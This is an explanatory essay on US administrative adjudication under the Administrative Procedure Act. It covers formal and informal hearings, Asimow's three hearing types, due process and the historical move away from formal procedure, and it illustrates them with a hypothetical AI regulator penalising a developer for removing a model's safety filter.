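# Would an AI regulator's hearings drift away from formal procedure, as US agency hearings did after the Administrative Procedure Act?

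## What are formal and informal adjudication?

In US administrative law, adjudication is a government agency's decision in a case about a particular party, such as whether a man qualifies for a disability benefit, or whether a company broke a safety rule and how much it should pay. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which Congress passed in 1946, sets out a trial-like hearing for some of these cases, with an independent judge, witnesses and a decision based only on the evidence from the hearing. Lawyers call this formal adjudication and everything else informal adjudication. The vast majority of agency cases are informal, according to *Informal Administrative Adjudication* (Harrington and Sheffner, 2021), an overview for the Congressional Research Service. A regulator of artificial intelligence (AI) would be adjudicating each time it fined a developer or ordered one of its models out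 of use.

### Agencies, rules and cases

The APA defines an agency as any authority of the US government other than Congress, the courts and the governments of the territories and the District of Columbia. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* text also excludes a few special bodies, such as courts martial. An authority counts even if it is part of a larger agency and answers to it, so the Act would cover an AI office within a government department as well as a free-standing commission.

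Agencies bind people mainly by making rules and by deciding cases. A rule applies to everyone in a class from a certain date onward. A decision settles how the law applies to a particular person, usually because of something that person has already done. Two Supreme Court cases on property tax in Denver show why the difference matters. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had charged a special tax to the owners in one district without giving them an oral hearing, and the Court held that this violated the Constitution. In *Bi-Metallic* (1915), two state boards had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver, also without a hearing, and the Court let the increase stand. It explained that *Londoner* had involved a small number of people "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds" (quoted in Harrington and Sheffner). A person whom the government singles out therefore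 has a claim to a hearing that a member of the general public lacks.

The APA's wording blurs this line. Its definition of a rule includes statements of "particular applicability and future effect", which read literally would cover an order telling one company to stop doing something, though nobody reads it that way. Michael Asimow, a law professor who has written several reports on agency hearings for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), the federal body that studies administrative procedure, calls the definitions defective. His *Fair Procedure in Informal Adjudication* (2023) quotes the advice of Antonin Scalia, then a professor, to treat the central definition with "benign disregard". An order to one developer to withdraw one model is therefore adjudication, even though its effect is in the future.

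US agencies decide cases themselves, rather than leaving them all to the courts, partly because there are so many. The immigration courts, which belong to the Department of Justice and not to the judiciary, received more than 300,000 cases a year between 2018 and 2020. Agency staff also have to decide each application, or propose each penalty, before there is anything to dispute, and Congress has often found it convenient to let the same agency hear the dispute. Hearing cases lets agencies develop policy case by case, and the Supreme Court has largely let them choose between doing that and issuing a general rule.

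Suppose that Congress has created an AI regulator, and that a developer needs its permission to release a powerful model. The regulator agrees, on condition that a filter against requests for help with biological weapons stays on. Months later, the regulator's investigators conclude that the developer has released a version without the filter, and they propose a fine and the withdrawal of the permission. The developer answers that this was not a release, because the version was a test copy that only a few partners could access. The APA defines a "license" to include any "form of permission", so the permission would be a licence, and the fine and the withdrawal would both be sanctions under the Act.

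### A formal hearing, step by step

Sections 554, 556 and 557 of title 5 of the United States Code contain the APA's formal procedure. They apply when another statute calls for a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". Courts have long disagreed about what that phrase covers. Even when a statute does call for such a decision, section 554 exempts six kinds of case, including those that a court will later try afresh, those involving the conduct of military or foreign affairs, and those decided solely on inspections or tests. The exemption for tests could matter a lot to an AI regulator that withdrew a permission only because a model had failed a prescribed evaluation. It would not apply in the invented case, since no test can settle what counts as a release.

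The regulator must first tell the developer, in good time, when and where the hearing will take place, what legal authority it relies on, and which matters of fact and law it asserts. The two sides can then exchange arguments and settlement offers, as far as time and the public interest permit. Only the issues they cannot agree on go to a hearing.

Section 556 governs the hearing. The agency's head or, at a commission, its members may preside, but the presiding officer is generally an administrative law judge (ALJ), an agency judge with statutory protection from the agency's control. The ALJ can put witnesses under oath, issue subpoenas where the law allows them, and rule on what evidence comes in. Whoever seeks the order, here the regulator's staff, bears the burden of proof. Almost any oral or documentary evidence is admissible unless it is irrelevant, immaterial or repetitious, a looser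 standard than a court's.

The developer may present its own case, rebut the staff's, and cross-examine witnesses as far as a "full and true disclosure of the facts" requires, so the ALJ has room to cut questioning short. Still, an engineer who had told investigators that the filter was off could expect the developer's lawyer to ask how she knew and who could log in. When an agency decides benefit claims or applications for initial licences, the Act lets it take all or part of the evidence in writing if that prejudices no party. The Act gives no such option in a case about punishing a breach.

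The transcript, the exhibits and the parties' filings then form the record, and the decision must rest on that record alone. If the ALJ has read in a newspaper that strangers were using the unfiltered model, the ALJ can't rely on the article unless somebody puts it in evidence. An agency can take "official notice" of a fact outside the record, accepting it without proof, but the developer may then ask for a chance to rebut it.

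A closed record does little good if people can lobby the judge in private, so section 554 forbids the ALJ to consult anyone on a disputed fact unless all parties have notice and a chance to take part. Section 557, printed in full on the Office of the Federal Register's *Administrative Procedure Act* page, adds a wider ban on private contacts about the merits between people outside the agency with an interest in the case and anyone inside who is likely to help decide it. For example, the developer's chief executive and a commissioner may not telephone each other about the merits. An official who receives such a message must place it on the public record. A company that knowingly broke the ban may have to show why it should not lose the case for that reason alone.

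Those rules deal mostly with outsiders. The rule for insiders, called separation of functions, bars people who investigate or prosecute a case from deciding it or advising the decider. An ALJ may not work under anyone who does investigative or prosecuting work for the agency. An investigator on the case may appear at the hearing as a witness or counsel, but may not help with the decision afterwards, in that case or a factually related one. The reason, according to *Grolier v. FTC*, a 1980 appeals court ruling cited by Harrington and Sheffner, is that earlier work on a case can leave a person with a "will to win".

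Two exceptions to the rule are relevant to the example. The rule does not cover applications for first licences, so if the question had been whether to allow the model's release, the engineers who examined it could have advised the decider privately. It also does not cover the heads of the agency, so the same commissioners who approved the charges against the developer may make the final decision on them.

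After the hearing the parties propose findings, and the ALJ writes an initial decision with reasons on every material issue of fact, law and discretion. It becomes the agency's decision unless a party appeals or the agency takes the case up itself. On review, the agency has all the powers it would have had in deciding the case from the start. Commissioners who think the ALJ was wrong about the test copy can find otherwise on the same record and give their reasons. The ALJ's independence protects the making of the record and the first ruling on it, but the agency's political leadership has the final say within the agency.

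A court reviews the agency's decision only once it is final. Under the judicial review provisions, which follow *Form and venue of proceeding* in the U.S. Code, the court checks the decision for errors of law and procedure and asks whether "substantial evidence" in the record supports the findings. It does not hold a new trial. Either the agency or the court may put the order on hold during the review. The developer can skip the appeal to the commissioners and go directly to court, unless an agency rule requires the appeal and suspends the order while the appeal is pending.

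### Types A, B and C

Despite its name, informal adjudication is often not casual. When a federal employee brings a discrimination claim to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the hearing is adversarial, with discovery (the compulsory exchange of evidence beforehand), witnesses and cross-examination. This is still informal adjudication because sections 554, 556 and 557 of the Administrative Procedure Act do not govern it. Most formal hearings, by contrast, are Social Security disability cases, in which the administrative law judge (ALJ) does much of the questioning and no government lawyer opposes the claimant.

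Asimow instead sorts cases by whether the law requires an evidentiary hearing and, if so, which law. He defines an evidentiary hearing as a proceeding separate from the investigation, before a neutral decider who may rely only on the record. The hearing can be entirely in writing.

Type A is formal adjudication under the APA. Type B covers evidentiary hearings that a statute, regulation, executive order or the Constitution requires without triggering the APA's hearing provisions. Examples include hearings before the immigration courts, the Board of Veterans' Appeals and the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, which hears disputes over whether patents are valid. Each agency's own statute and rules set the procedural details, and the presiding official is usually not an ALJ.

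In Type C the law requires no evidentiary hearing. Type C decisions range from a forest ranger choosing who gets the last campsite to the approval of new drugs and the chartering of national banks. Officials exchange documents with the applicant, hold meetings, inspect, and decide. Asimow distinguishes the "frontline decision", made by the staff who first look at the matter, from the "primary decision", which resolves the dispute if the private party objects. The primary decider in Types A and B had no part in the frontline decision, but in Type C the same person often makes both, and the two can merge into one.

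An anti-discrimination programme at the Department of Agriculture suggests that some claims may be harder to prove without a trial-type hearing. Farmers who believe the department refused them a loan because of their race can complain to its civil rights office, where an investigator interviews the people involved and an adjudicator decides from the file. In the 2022 fiscal year the office decided 82 complaints on the merits and upheld one. Asimow attributes this to the lack of such a hearing, since documents will not show that a loan officer helped white applicants with their forms and left Black applicants to manage alone. He suggests converting the programme to Type B. His explanation is plausible, but it is also possible that most of the complaints were weak.

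The word "informal" has two meanings in the literature. Harrington and Sheffner follow the traditional usage, in which it covers both Type B and Type C. Asimow uses it only for Type C, and calls the wider usage imprecise because Type B hearings are often at least as formal as Type A hearings. He has a point, but the wider usage is more common, so this report uses "informal adjudication" in that sense and calls the narrower class "Type C decisions".

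### The rules that cover every case

A few provisions of the APA apply to both formal and informal adjudication, unless another statute displaces them. Under section 555, in the same National Archives text, anyone an agency compels to appear has the right to a lawyer, and every party may appear in person or through counsel. The agency must finish the matter within a reasonable time. If it denies a written application or request, it must say so promptly and briefly explain why. Asimow thinks this duty to explain may be the most significant part of the section. It would do little for the developer in the example, who has requested nothing and is trying to avoid a penalty.

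Section 558 would protect the developer more, at least on paper. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or withdraw a licence, it must give the holder written notice of the facts that may justify the step and an opportunity to come into compliance. The developer could switch the filter back on and keep its permission. But the National Archives' text of the section makes exceptions for wilful breaches and for cases where "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise", and a regulator worried about biological weapons would presumably invoke one or both. Even when neither exception applies, the section does not entitle the licence holder to a hearing.

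The remaining general protection is judicial review. In Type C a court asks whether the decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious", looking only at the reasons the agency itself gave and the materials its officials considered. Those reasons can be short. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973) the Supreme Court accepted an explanation for refusing a bank charter that amounted to one sentence about unfavourable factors. Courts often require as much factual support under the arbitrary-or-capricious test as under the substantial-evidence test, but in Type C the agency can draw that support from its own files and expertise, which the other side may have had no opportunity to contest. A company that wins on a procedural point usually gets a second decision from the same agency, often with the same result and better reasons.

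Courts may not add to this list of protections just because they think it is too short. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990), a government insurer of pensions had ordered a company to take back responsibility for its pension plans. The appeals court faulted the insurer, partly because it had not shown the company the material it relied on or let the company offer contrary evidence. The Supreme Court held that the insurer had lawfully used informal adjudication under section 555, which requires neither.

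### The constitutional minimum

Whatever the statutes require, the Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving a person of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". The clause applies to fines because money is property. It usually applies to a licence too, if the holder is entitled to keep it as long as they follow the rules. It does not protect a benefit that officials are free to grant or refuse, so it does not apply to most Type C decisions.

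How much process is due depends on the circumstances. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court had demanded something close to a trial before a state cut off welfare payments. Six years later George Eldridge, whose disability benefits the government had stopped, argued that he too should have had an evidentiary hearing first. Justice Lewis Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote the opinion rejecting his claim, and it told courts to weigh three factors:

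- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the extra safeguards.

The Court reasoned that disability decisions depended largely on doctors' written reports, so a hearing beforehand would add little accuracy, and Eldridge could have one afterwards. The minimum can be much lower when less is at stake. Under *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), a pupil facing a ten-day suspension is entitled to hear the accusation and the evidence and to give their side, but not to a lawyer or a neutral judge.

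For the AI developer, the factors would probably favor a hearing before the fine but not before the withdrawal. Nobody is harmed if the fine waits, so the government has little reason to deny the company a hearing first. Each day that an unfiltered model stays in public use may carry a risk, and the Court has never held that a hearing must always come before the government acts. The second factor depends on what the parties dispute. If server logs show who had access, an exchange of documents may work as well as a trial. If the dispute is about what the company's managers intended by a "test copy", the developer has a much better argument for calling witnesses.

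### What the developer would receive

The table compares the three types as applied to the contested charge that the developer released the model in breach of its condition. The Type B entries describe common practice, which a particular statute could change.

| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who resolves the dispute | An ALJ | A neutral official, usually not an ALJ | An official who may have worked on the original finding |
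| Cross-examination of the regulator's witnesses | Yes, as far as the facts require it | Usually | No |
| Basis of the decision | The hearing record only | The hearing record only | Anything officials have collected or know |
| Private contacts with the decider | The APA forbids them | Usually forbidden, often only by agency guidance or custom | Routine |
| Investigators advising the decider | The APA forbids it | Depends on the regulator's statute and rules | Permitted |
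| Court's test for the facts | Substantial evidence | Usually substantial evidence | Arbitrary or capricious, unless a statute provides a new trial |

Of the three columns, Type C is the least secure way to impose a fine. If due process demands an evidentiary hearing, then by Asimow's definition the case is Type B, whatever the regulator calls it. The usual way to avoid this problem is to offer a full retrial in court. For example, the Department of Agriculture can bar a shop from the food stamp programme for a year without an evidentiary hearing. An appeals court upheld this in 1983 because the shop could have a judge examine the alleged violation afresh. Asimow treats an emergency order that suspends the model at once, with a hearing to follow, as a preliminary stage of a Type A or Type B case, so it does not belong in the Type C column.

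## Did US agencies move away from formal hearings after 1946?

Most hearings in US agencies are now informal, and some scholars describe this as a retreat from what Congress intended in 1946. In *Slip Slidin' Away* (2017), law professor William Funk argues that agencies have consistently resisted the APA's formal procedures, by lobbying Congress for other procedures and by reading unclear statutes as not requiring formal ones. He gives many examples. But Congress also created many programmes that never had formal hearings, so the informal hearings in those programmes aren't a retreat.

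### The compromise of 1946

The main complaint behind the APA was that agencies acted as prosecutor and judge in the same case. In 1937 a committee on the management of government told President Franklin Roosevelt that members of regulatory commissions were doing both jobs, and that this damaged fairness and public confidence. In 1939 Roosevelt had the Attorney General appoint another committee to study agency procedure. Before it reported, Congress passed the Walter-Logan bill, which set a rigid standard procedure for agencies, and Roosevelt vetoed it in December 1940. The committee finished its work the following month. Its members agreed that the people who hear cases should be separate from the people who investigate them, but they disagreed about how far to go and proposed two different bills. The war then delayed legislation.

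Congress returned to the subject in 1945. It invited every agency to comment on the bill, revised it and asked for criticism again. Both houses passed the final bill without opposition, and President Harry Truman signed it on June 11, 1946.

According to Funk, some people wanted formal procedure to be the general rule for agency cases before the Act passed, and the administration resisted. It won the list of exempt cases in section 554, a few of which could be serious for the person concerned. Under the early reading of the exemption for inspections and tests, for instance, the Coast Guard could revoke a ship's certificate of seaworthiness without a formal hearing. The administration's bigger win was the phrase that limits formal hearings to cases where another statute calls for a decision "on the record". An earlier draft had covered hearings required "by law", and the Attorney General had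 suggested "by statute or Constitution", but the final text has only "by statute".

The APA therefore did not by itself entitle anyone to a formal hearing. It described the procedure and left Congress to decide, each time it set up a programme, whether to require it. The Act also allowed officials specially designated by another statute to preside in place of the new hearing examiners, as ALJs were called until 1978. The examiners' status was a late compromise. In a 1953 case about their independence, the U.S. Supreme Court recalled that opinions on the question still differed widely in June 1945, before Congress settled on protecting them within the ordinary civil service.

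### Seven months of formal deportation hearings

Immigration officials arrested Wong Yang Sung, a Chinese sailor, for overstaying his shore leave. An immigration inspector heard his case and recommended deportation. Wong asked a court to release him, on the sole ground that the hearing had not followed the APA. The government admitted that it had not, but argued that the Act did not apply because the deportation statute never mentioned a hearing. The hearing requirement came from a 1903 decision in which the Supreme Court had read one into an earlier deportation law to keep it constitutional.

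Justice Robert Jackson, who as Attorney General had sent the procedure committee's report to Congress nine years earlier, wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath* (1950). He thought Wong's deportation hearing was a perfect example of what the committee had condemned. No separate prosecutor was present, so the presiding inspector had to question the government's witnesses, cross-examine Wong's, and present the evidence for the charges. He might also have to add a charge of his own and then hear the evidence on it. The rules barred him from hearing a case he had investigated unless the person facing deportation agreed, but he did investigate similar cases, and a colleague whose work he judged might later judge his.

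Jackson held that a hearing the Constitution compels counts as one "required by statute". He doubted that Congress meant to be less careful about fairness in hearings the Constitution demanded than in hearings Congress had merely chosen to provide. The government also objected to the expense, but Jackson wrote that nearly every agency would face added expense and that Congress had decided fairness was worth it. If Congress disagreed about deportation it could say so, he added, since agencies, unlike the people being deported, had "ready and persuasive access to the legislative ear". Justice Stanley Reed dissented because he thought immigration inspectors were among the specially designated officials whom the Act allowed to preside.

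Jackson was right that the agencies had access to Congress. The Justice Department had been asking for an exemption since 1948, when a lower court first ruled against it. Congress put one into a supplementary spending law in September 1950, seven months after the Supreme Court's decision. In 1952 it replaced the exemption with a complete deportation procedure in the Immigration and Nationality Act.

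Carlos Marcello, whom the government wanted to deport because of a 1938 marijuana conviction, argued that the new immigration statute had made the APA apply to deportation hearings again. The officer who heard his case worked under immigration officials with enforcement duties, which the APA forbids. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marcello v. Bonds* (1955), Justice Tom Clark compared the two statutes. The immigration statute, much like the APA, provided for notice, counsel, cross-examination and a decision on the record. But it let the same officer present the government's case and decide it, under the Attorney General's supervision. Clark concluded that Congress had modeled the statute on the APA and intended the differences, especially because the same two legislators had sponsored both Acts. The Court would not require Congress to use "magical passwords" to create an exemption. It rejected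 Marcello's due process argument in one paragraph, relying on long-standing practice and Congress's broad powers over immigration.

Deportation is now one of the largest hearing programmes outside the APA, so its history matters here. Deportation hearings were informal before 1946. The APA governed them for seven months because a court ruled, over the government's objection, that it applied. Congress then deliberately replaced the formal hearings with Type B hearings. This illustrates an agency's influence in Congress better than it illustrates drift, because the immigration service had never wanted to hold formal hearings.

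The wider rule in *Wong Yang Sung*, that a hearing compelled by due process must be formal, continued to apply to other agencies. In 1951 the government's lawyers conceded a case on that basis because the Post Office had held no formal hearing before barring someone from using the mails. Lower courts later weakened the rule, and some also gave a narrow reading to the statutory words that trigger a formal hearing.

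### Counting the judges

Funk offers one measure of the decline in formal hearings, the number of administrative law judges. Agencies other than the Social Security Administration employed 464 in 1980 and 257 in 2016, a drop of about 45%. Over the same period the number fell from eight to five at the Securities and Exchange Commission and from seven to four at the Environmental Protection Agency, although both agencies' enforcement work had if anything grown. Funk took the 1980 total from an article by Antonin Scalia and the 2016 total from the Office of Personnel Management.

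Funk calls this measure imperfect, and it has several weaknesses. It counts judges rather than hearings, and a change of three judges at one agency might reflect only a few retirements. Agencies also lend ALJs to each other under formal agreements, as the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Sharing of Administrative Law Judges among Agencies* (2025) describes, so an agency can hold formal hearings with a borrowed judge. Congress abolished two agencies that had relied on formal hearings, the Civil Aeronautics Board at the start of 1985 and the Interstate Commerce Commission at the end of 1995. Funk's totals do not separate the posts lost when those agencies closed from posts that an agency chose not to fill.

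Kent Barnett's *Against Administrative Judges* (2016) cites a total of 1,584 ALJs in 2010, of whom 1,334 worked for Social Security. That leaves 250 at all other agencies, almost the same as Funk's figure for 2016, so the fall he describes was over by 2010.

Estimates of the number of other adjudicators are much rougher, because the government doesn't regularly count them and researchers have to ask each agency. John Frye, an ALJ, did so in 1992, and Raymond Limon of the Office of Personnel Management did in 2002. Barnett and Russell Wheeler carried out the most recent survey for ACUS with Logan Cornett and Malia Reddick, and reported it in *Non-ALJ Adjudicators in Federal Agencies* (2018). The Congressional Research Service (2022) was still using the survey's figures. As of its March 2024 update, the *Administrative law judge* page on Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US politics, listed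 2017 as the latest year with comprehensive data.

| Year | How the figures were gathered | ALJs | Non-ALJ adjudicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Frye's survey of 48 agencies | Not counted | 2,692 |
| 2002 | Limon's survey of more than 80 agencies and offices | 1,351 | 3,370 |
| 2010 | Office of Personnel Management records | 1,584 | Not counted |
| 2017 | ACUS survey of agencies | Nearly 2,000 | More than 10,000 |

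Most of the growth in the right-hand column probably comes from a change in whom the agencies chose to include. Barnett found that the Department of Veterans Affairs reported 1,692 adjudicators in 1992 and only 306 in 2002, because it left out its regional administrators the second time. The Department of Commerce went from 58 to 1,097, mainly by adding about 1,000 patent examiners, and the Treasury from 21 to 950 by adding staff of the tax service. Without these three departments, the total rises from roughly 920 in 1992 to 1,020 in 2002, and some of that rise may be because Limon heard from more agencies than Frye. The later jump past 10,000 is too big to come from hiring alone, and the inclusion of patent examiners is probably part of the explanation again. Patent examiners do decide cases, in the sense of granting or refusing patents, but agencies have not hired them to replace ALJs.

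The surveys establish that administrative law judges (ALJs) are a minority of the people who decide agency cases, but they can't establish a trend. The total number of ALJs has risen since 2002 because Social Security accounts for most of them, and lawyers still dispute whether the law requires even Social Security hearings to be formal. If it doesn't, Congress has ordered very little formal adjudication.

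### Why agencies prefer other hearings

Agencies' motives for moving away from formal hearings are better documented than the move itself. In a 1993 study of penalty hearings for the Administrative Conference of the United States, Funk concluded that agencies disliked the administrative law judge (ALJ) more than any other part of formal adjudication. Officials told him that ALJs wanted to make "a federal case" out of everything. Agencies could do little about a slow or bad judge, since ALJs are exempt from performance reviews and an agency must prove good cause before an outside board to discipline one. When Social Security set its judges a goal of 500 to 700 decisions a year, their association sued, and the agency took two years to win. Agencies have also had less say in hiring ALJs than in hiring other hearing officers.

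Control over policy is another reason for agencies to use non-ALJ adjudicators, who often come from inside the agency and do other work there, so they know its policies. Barnett notes that defenders of the practice count this as expertise. The reason is weaker than it sounds, because agency heads have the final say over an ALJ's decision anyway, although they can't manage the ALJ during the case.

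Agencies also say that informal hearings are faster and cheaper. The EPA is a good test because it uses both kinds. Its informal penalty cases are heard not by an ALJ but by a "Regional Judicial Officer", an agency lawyer who may also investigate cases, though not ones he or she is hearing. The rules are otherwise almost identical. The EPA first planned a separate, looser set for informal cases, but instead it moved some of the looser rules into its formal hearings and used one set for both. Funk found in 1993 that informal penalty cases took about as much time and effort as formal ones, and Barnett later reached similar conclusions across a wider range of programmes. Barnett also calculated that about half of non-ALJ adjudicators earned nearly as much as ALJs, the same, or more. Even on assumptions that favoured the agencies, he estimated that almost every agency could save less than $3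 million.

Formal hearings can evidently handle large caseloads if the agency keeps them simple, as Social Security does. Administrative law judges (ALJs) decided over 250,000 cases in 1990. Caseload therefore seems a weaker reason for the move away from formal hearings than one might expect, even though non-ALJ adjudicators presided over more than 550,000 proceedings a year by 2002.

A less obvious motive for avoiding formal hearings is lawyers' fees. Under the Equal Access to Justice Act, a private party who beats the government can sometimes recover these fees, but in agency cases only if the hearing was a formal adjudication under section 554. A man named Collord won a dispute with the Department of the Interior over a mining claim, after a hearing before an ALJ that met every requirement of that section. When he asked for his fees, the department replied that it had held the hearing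 as a matter of policy, not because a statute required it. An appeals court disagreed in 1998, citing *Wong Yang Sung* and reasoning that a mining claim is property, so due process had required the hearing.

Agencies have also lobbied Congress for less formal hearings, and the Justice Department's success in 1950 is the clearest case on record. Between 1986 and 1990 Congress passed six statutes that let the EPA impose fines after hearings outside the APA, in areas such as air pollution, drinking water and oil spills. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 contains at least one similar provision. Funk says in general terms that agencies lobby for such procedures, but he doesn't trace who asked for the six EPA statutes. Members of Congress may have wanted quick, modest fines without being lobbied.

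### Informal from the start?

Lawyers usually think of the APA as a common framework for all agencies. In *The Exceptionalism Norm in Administrative Adjudication*, Emily Bremer (2019), a law professor at Notre Dame, accepts that this is true of rulemaking and judicial review, where judges and scholars tend to reject an agency's claim to special treatment. But she argues that special treatment is normal in adjudication, and that Congress, the courts, agencies and scholars have all embraced it. Bremer (2020) compares Social Security, the patent board, the immigration courts and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which hear cases in quite different ways. If she is right, agencies are not solely to blame for departing from the APA.

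Bremer has also examined the research behind the Act. The Attorney General's committee sent lawyers to interview officials, sit in on proceedings and read files, and it produced 27 studies of individual agencies or fields. They show that agencies were already deciding most cases informally, under procedures that Congress had set in each agency's own statute. In its final report, the committee described adjudication as having "two more or less distinct phases". An agency would first inspect, correspond and negotiate. It would hold a hearing, with witnesses and a record, only if a dispute remained.

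Few disputes reached a formal hearing. The Department of Labor found support for only about half of the complaints that government contractors had underpaid their workers. If more than $50 was due, it wrote to the employer setting out what was owed, and about 90% of those cases ended when the employer paid. The committee thought other officials went to a hearing too soon. The Department of Agriculture licensed live-poultry dealers in New York, many of them immigrants who had trouble with the forms, and it called a formal hearing as soon as an application looked doubtful. The committee suggested that one fair-minded investigator who spoke Yiddish might have achieved more.

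In Bremer's reading, the APA's drafters thought of informal and formal adjudication as consecutive stages of one process. Modern lawyers treat them as alternatives from which an agency picks one. Bremer's reading would explain why the Act has almost no rules for informal adjudication, since anyone still unhappy after that stage would get a formal hearing if their statute provided for one.

Bremer's history counts against part of the claim that agencies drifted away from formal hearings, because it shows that large numbers of informal decisions are nothing new. But it also supports the claim in part, because the committee understood a hearing to mean witnesses, cross-examination and a decision on the record before an examiner. Modern Type B hearings don't fit that scheme, since the dispute has reached the hearing stage and the APA still doesn't apply. Bremer accepts that there has been a widespread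 shift away from the formal provisions over the decades, and in *Failures, Successes, and Danger Ahead* (2023) she argues that the Act has failed in adjudication. She and Funk therefore disagree less than their starting points suggest.

People in 1946 may not all have had the same hearing in mind. The committee's 27 studies left out the immigration service, which a separate Labor Department committee examined. Deportation cases went to a hearing with witnesses and a written record, and the person presiding was also the prosecutor. So at least one large programme, which Congress later exempted, already had something close to a Type B hearing.

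### Three meanings of drift

Settlement is the easiest to rule out. No hearing takes place when a company pays a fine without contesting it, but most enforcement cases already ended this way before the APA. The share of cases that settle may have risen since 1946, but none of the counts above measures it.

Some agencies have dropped formal hearings. The EPA did so for permits to discharge pollution into water, and in 2006 an appeals court allowed it, overruling its own earlier decision. The nuclear regulator did something similar. Others have tried and met resistance. A 1986 law lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity markets, impose certain fines either after a formal hearing or by announcing a fine and then suing for it in a court that examines the facts afresh. The commission argued that the second route let it decide the case informally and have the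 court review only the commission's own file. By 2016 two district courts had rejected that argument. People usually mean cases like these when they talk about drift. It has happened, but the evidence consists of individual examples and Funk's count of judges, which the closure of whole agencies may partly explain.

The best-supported account is that Congress created new programmes, or rewrote old ones, without formal hearings, as it did in the 1952 deportation statute and the six EPA statutes. On this account, agencies that had formal hearings mostly kept them, while the government took on new work under other rules. Agencies often wanted those rules and sometimes asked for them, but Congress made the decision. An AI regulator would also be a new programme, so its hearings might be informal from the start unless its statute included the trigger words or something close to them.

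## How did courts decide when a formal hearing is required?

The APA's formal hearing provisions apply only if another statute requires a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". That statute is usually the one that created the programme, so an agency's duty to hold a formal hearing can depend on a few words in a law about clean water or hazardous waste. If Congress wrote "on the record", there is little dispute. Often it wrote only "hearing" or "public hearing", and appeals courts have disagreed for decades about whether those words require a formal hearing. Some presumed that Congress wanted one, and others presumed it did not. In 1989 an influential court began letting the agency decide, until the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024.

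The government at first favoured formal hearings when agencies decided cases, but not when they made rules. In its 1947 manual on the new Act, the Justice Department reasoned that when Congress requires a hearing before an agency decides a case, it ordinarily expects the agency to decide on the evidence from that hearing. The department saw a hearing on a proposed rule as more like one before a legislative committee, whose members can also use what they learn elsewhere. The presumption in favour of formal hearings did not extend to hearings that an agency may hold but need not, or that it holds only as its own policy. Funk cites another scholar's view that the manual was a political document, written to limit the Act's effect on agencies. If so, its support for formal hearings counts for more, because the department had reason to withhold it.

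### A hearing about boxcars

In the 1960s US railroads were chronically short of freight cars. In 1966 Congress let the Interstate Commerce Commission raise the daily charge railroads paid for using each other's cars, so that borrowers would return them sooner. The commission then spent three years on studies. Senators complained in 1969 that it held too many hearings and did too little, and its general counsel answered that it needed another hearing before it could act. By December the commission had changed its approach. It published the proposed charges, gave the railroads 60 days to object in writing, and refused every request for an oral hearing.

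In *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway Co.* (1973), two railroads lost a Supreme Court challenge to a rule made by the Interstate Commerce Commission. The commission's statute let it make rules "after hearing". Justice William Rehnquist's majority opinion held that this phrase did not mean the same as the APA's "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing", and that written comments were enough of a hearing. Congress did not have to use the APA's exact words to require a formal hearing, but it had to use words with the same meaning. A judge in a related case had found it hard to believe that the APA's drafters had in mind only the few statutes containing "on the record". Rehnquist replied that Congress had used that language and that such statutes did exist.

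Formal rulemaking has almost disappeared since then. But Rehnquist distinguished the new charges, which applied to every railroad, from a decision about disputed facts in a particular case. He wrote that the meaning of "hearing" would vary between the two settings, which left open what it means in adjudication. The Supreme Court has never settled that question. Several appeals courts applied his strict reading to adjudication anyway, which Funk considers a plain misreading. Harrington and Sheffner quote a 2004 decision in which one of these courts wrote that the APA requires a formal hearing with oral evidence only when a statute "explicitly calls for a hearing 'on the record.'"

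In a footnote that became important later, Rehnquist also wrote that no single agency is in charge of the APA, so an agency's interpretation of that Act does not carry the weight that its interpretation of its own statute might.

### Seabrook and the presumption of formality

The Public Service Company of New Hampshire wanted to build a nuclear power station at Seabrook and cool it with seawater, which it would return to the sea 39°F hotter. It needed a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and an exemption from the agency's heat limits. The Clean Water Act required an "opportunity for public hearing" on both. In 1975 the EPA's regional administrator held an informal hearing and approved the plan. Opponents then obtained a trial-type hearing before an ALJ, and the same official refused the permit based on the record of that hearing. The company appealed to the head of the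 EPA, who approved the plan after appointing six EPA experts to advise him.

Two groups of opponents argued that the last step had broken the APA's rules for formal hearings. The EPA replied that those rules did not apply because the Clean Water Act lacked the words "on the record". In *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. Costle* (1978), Chief Judge Frank Coffin of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, sided with the opponents on this point. He reasoned that the EPA had to decide disputed facts about one company and one estuary, and that Congress had designed the formal procedures for that sort of decision. Without a closed record, the decision might depend on evidence that no court would see. Coffin also relied on the 1947 manual, and presumed that any hearing Congress requires in an adjudication must be on the record unless the statute indicates otherwise.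 Appeals courts in Chicago and San Francisco had already reached the same result under the Clean Water Act.

In the Seabrook case, the formal rules exposed a gap in the evidence but did not change the final result. The company had supplied too little data on how much heat the local species could stand, and the six experts filled the gap with scientific literature that nobody had put in the record. That would have been unremarkable under informal procedure, but it was unlawful under section 556 because the agency's staff had in effect helped the company meet its burden of proof. The court sent the case back to the agency. The plant still got its exemption, and the same court upheld it the next year, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. Costle* (1979).

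### Why courts can't write their own procedures

Less than two months after the Seabrook ruling, the Supreme Court held in *Vermont Yankee v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978) that agencies may offer more procedure than the law requires, but courts may hardly ever demand more than Congress and the Constitution do. A judge who thought an agency's hearing was inadequate could therefore rarely order one extra safeguard, such as cross-examination, without imposing the whole formal procedure. The case concerned a rule on the environmental effects of nuclear fuel, including its waste. The regulator had allowed oral statements but no cross-examination, and an appeals court had set aside part of the rule because it thought the procedures inadequate. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It reasoned that if judges could add steps afterwards, agencies would never know in advance what was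 enough and would hold a full trial every time to be safe.

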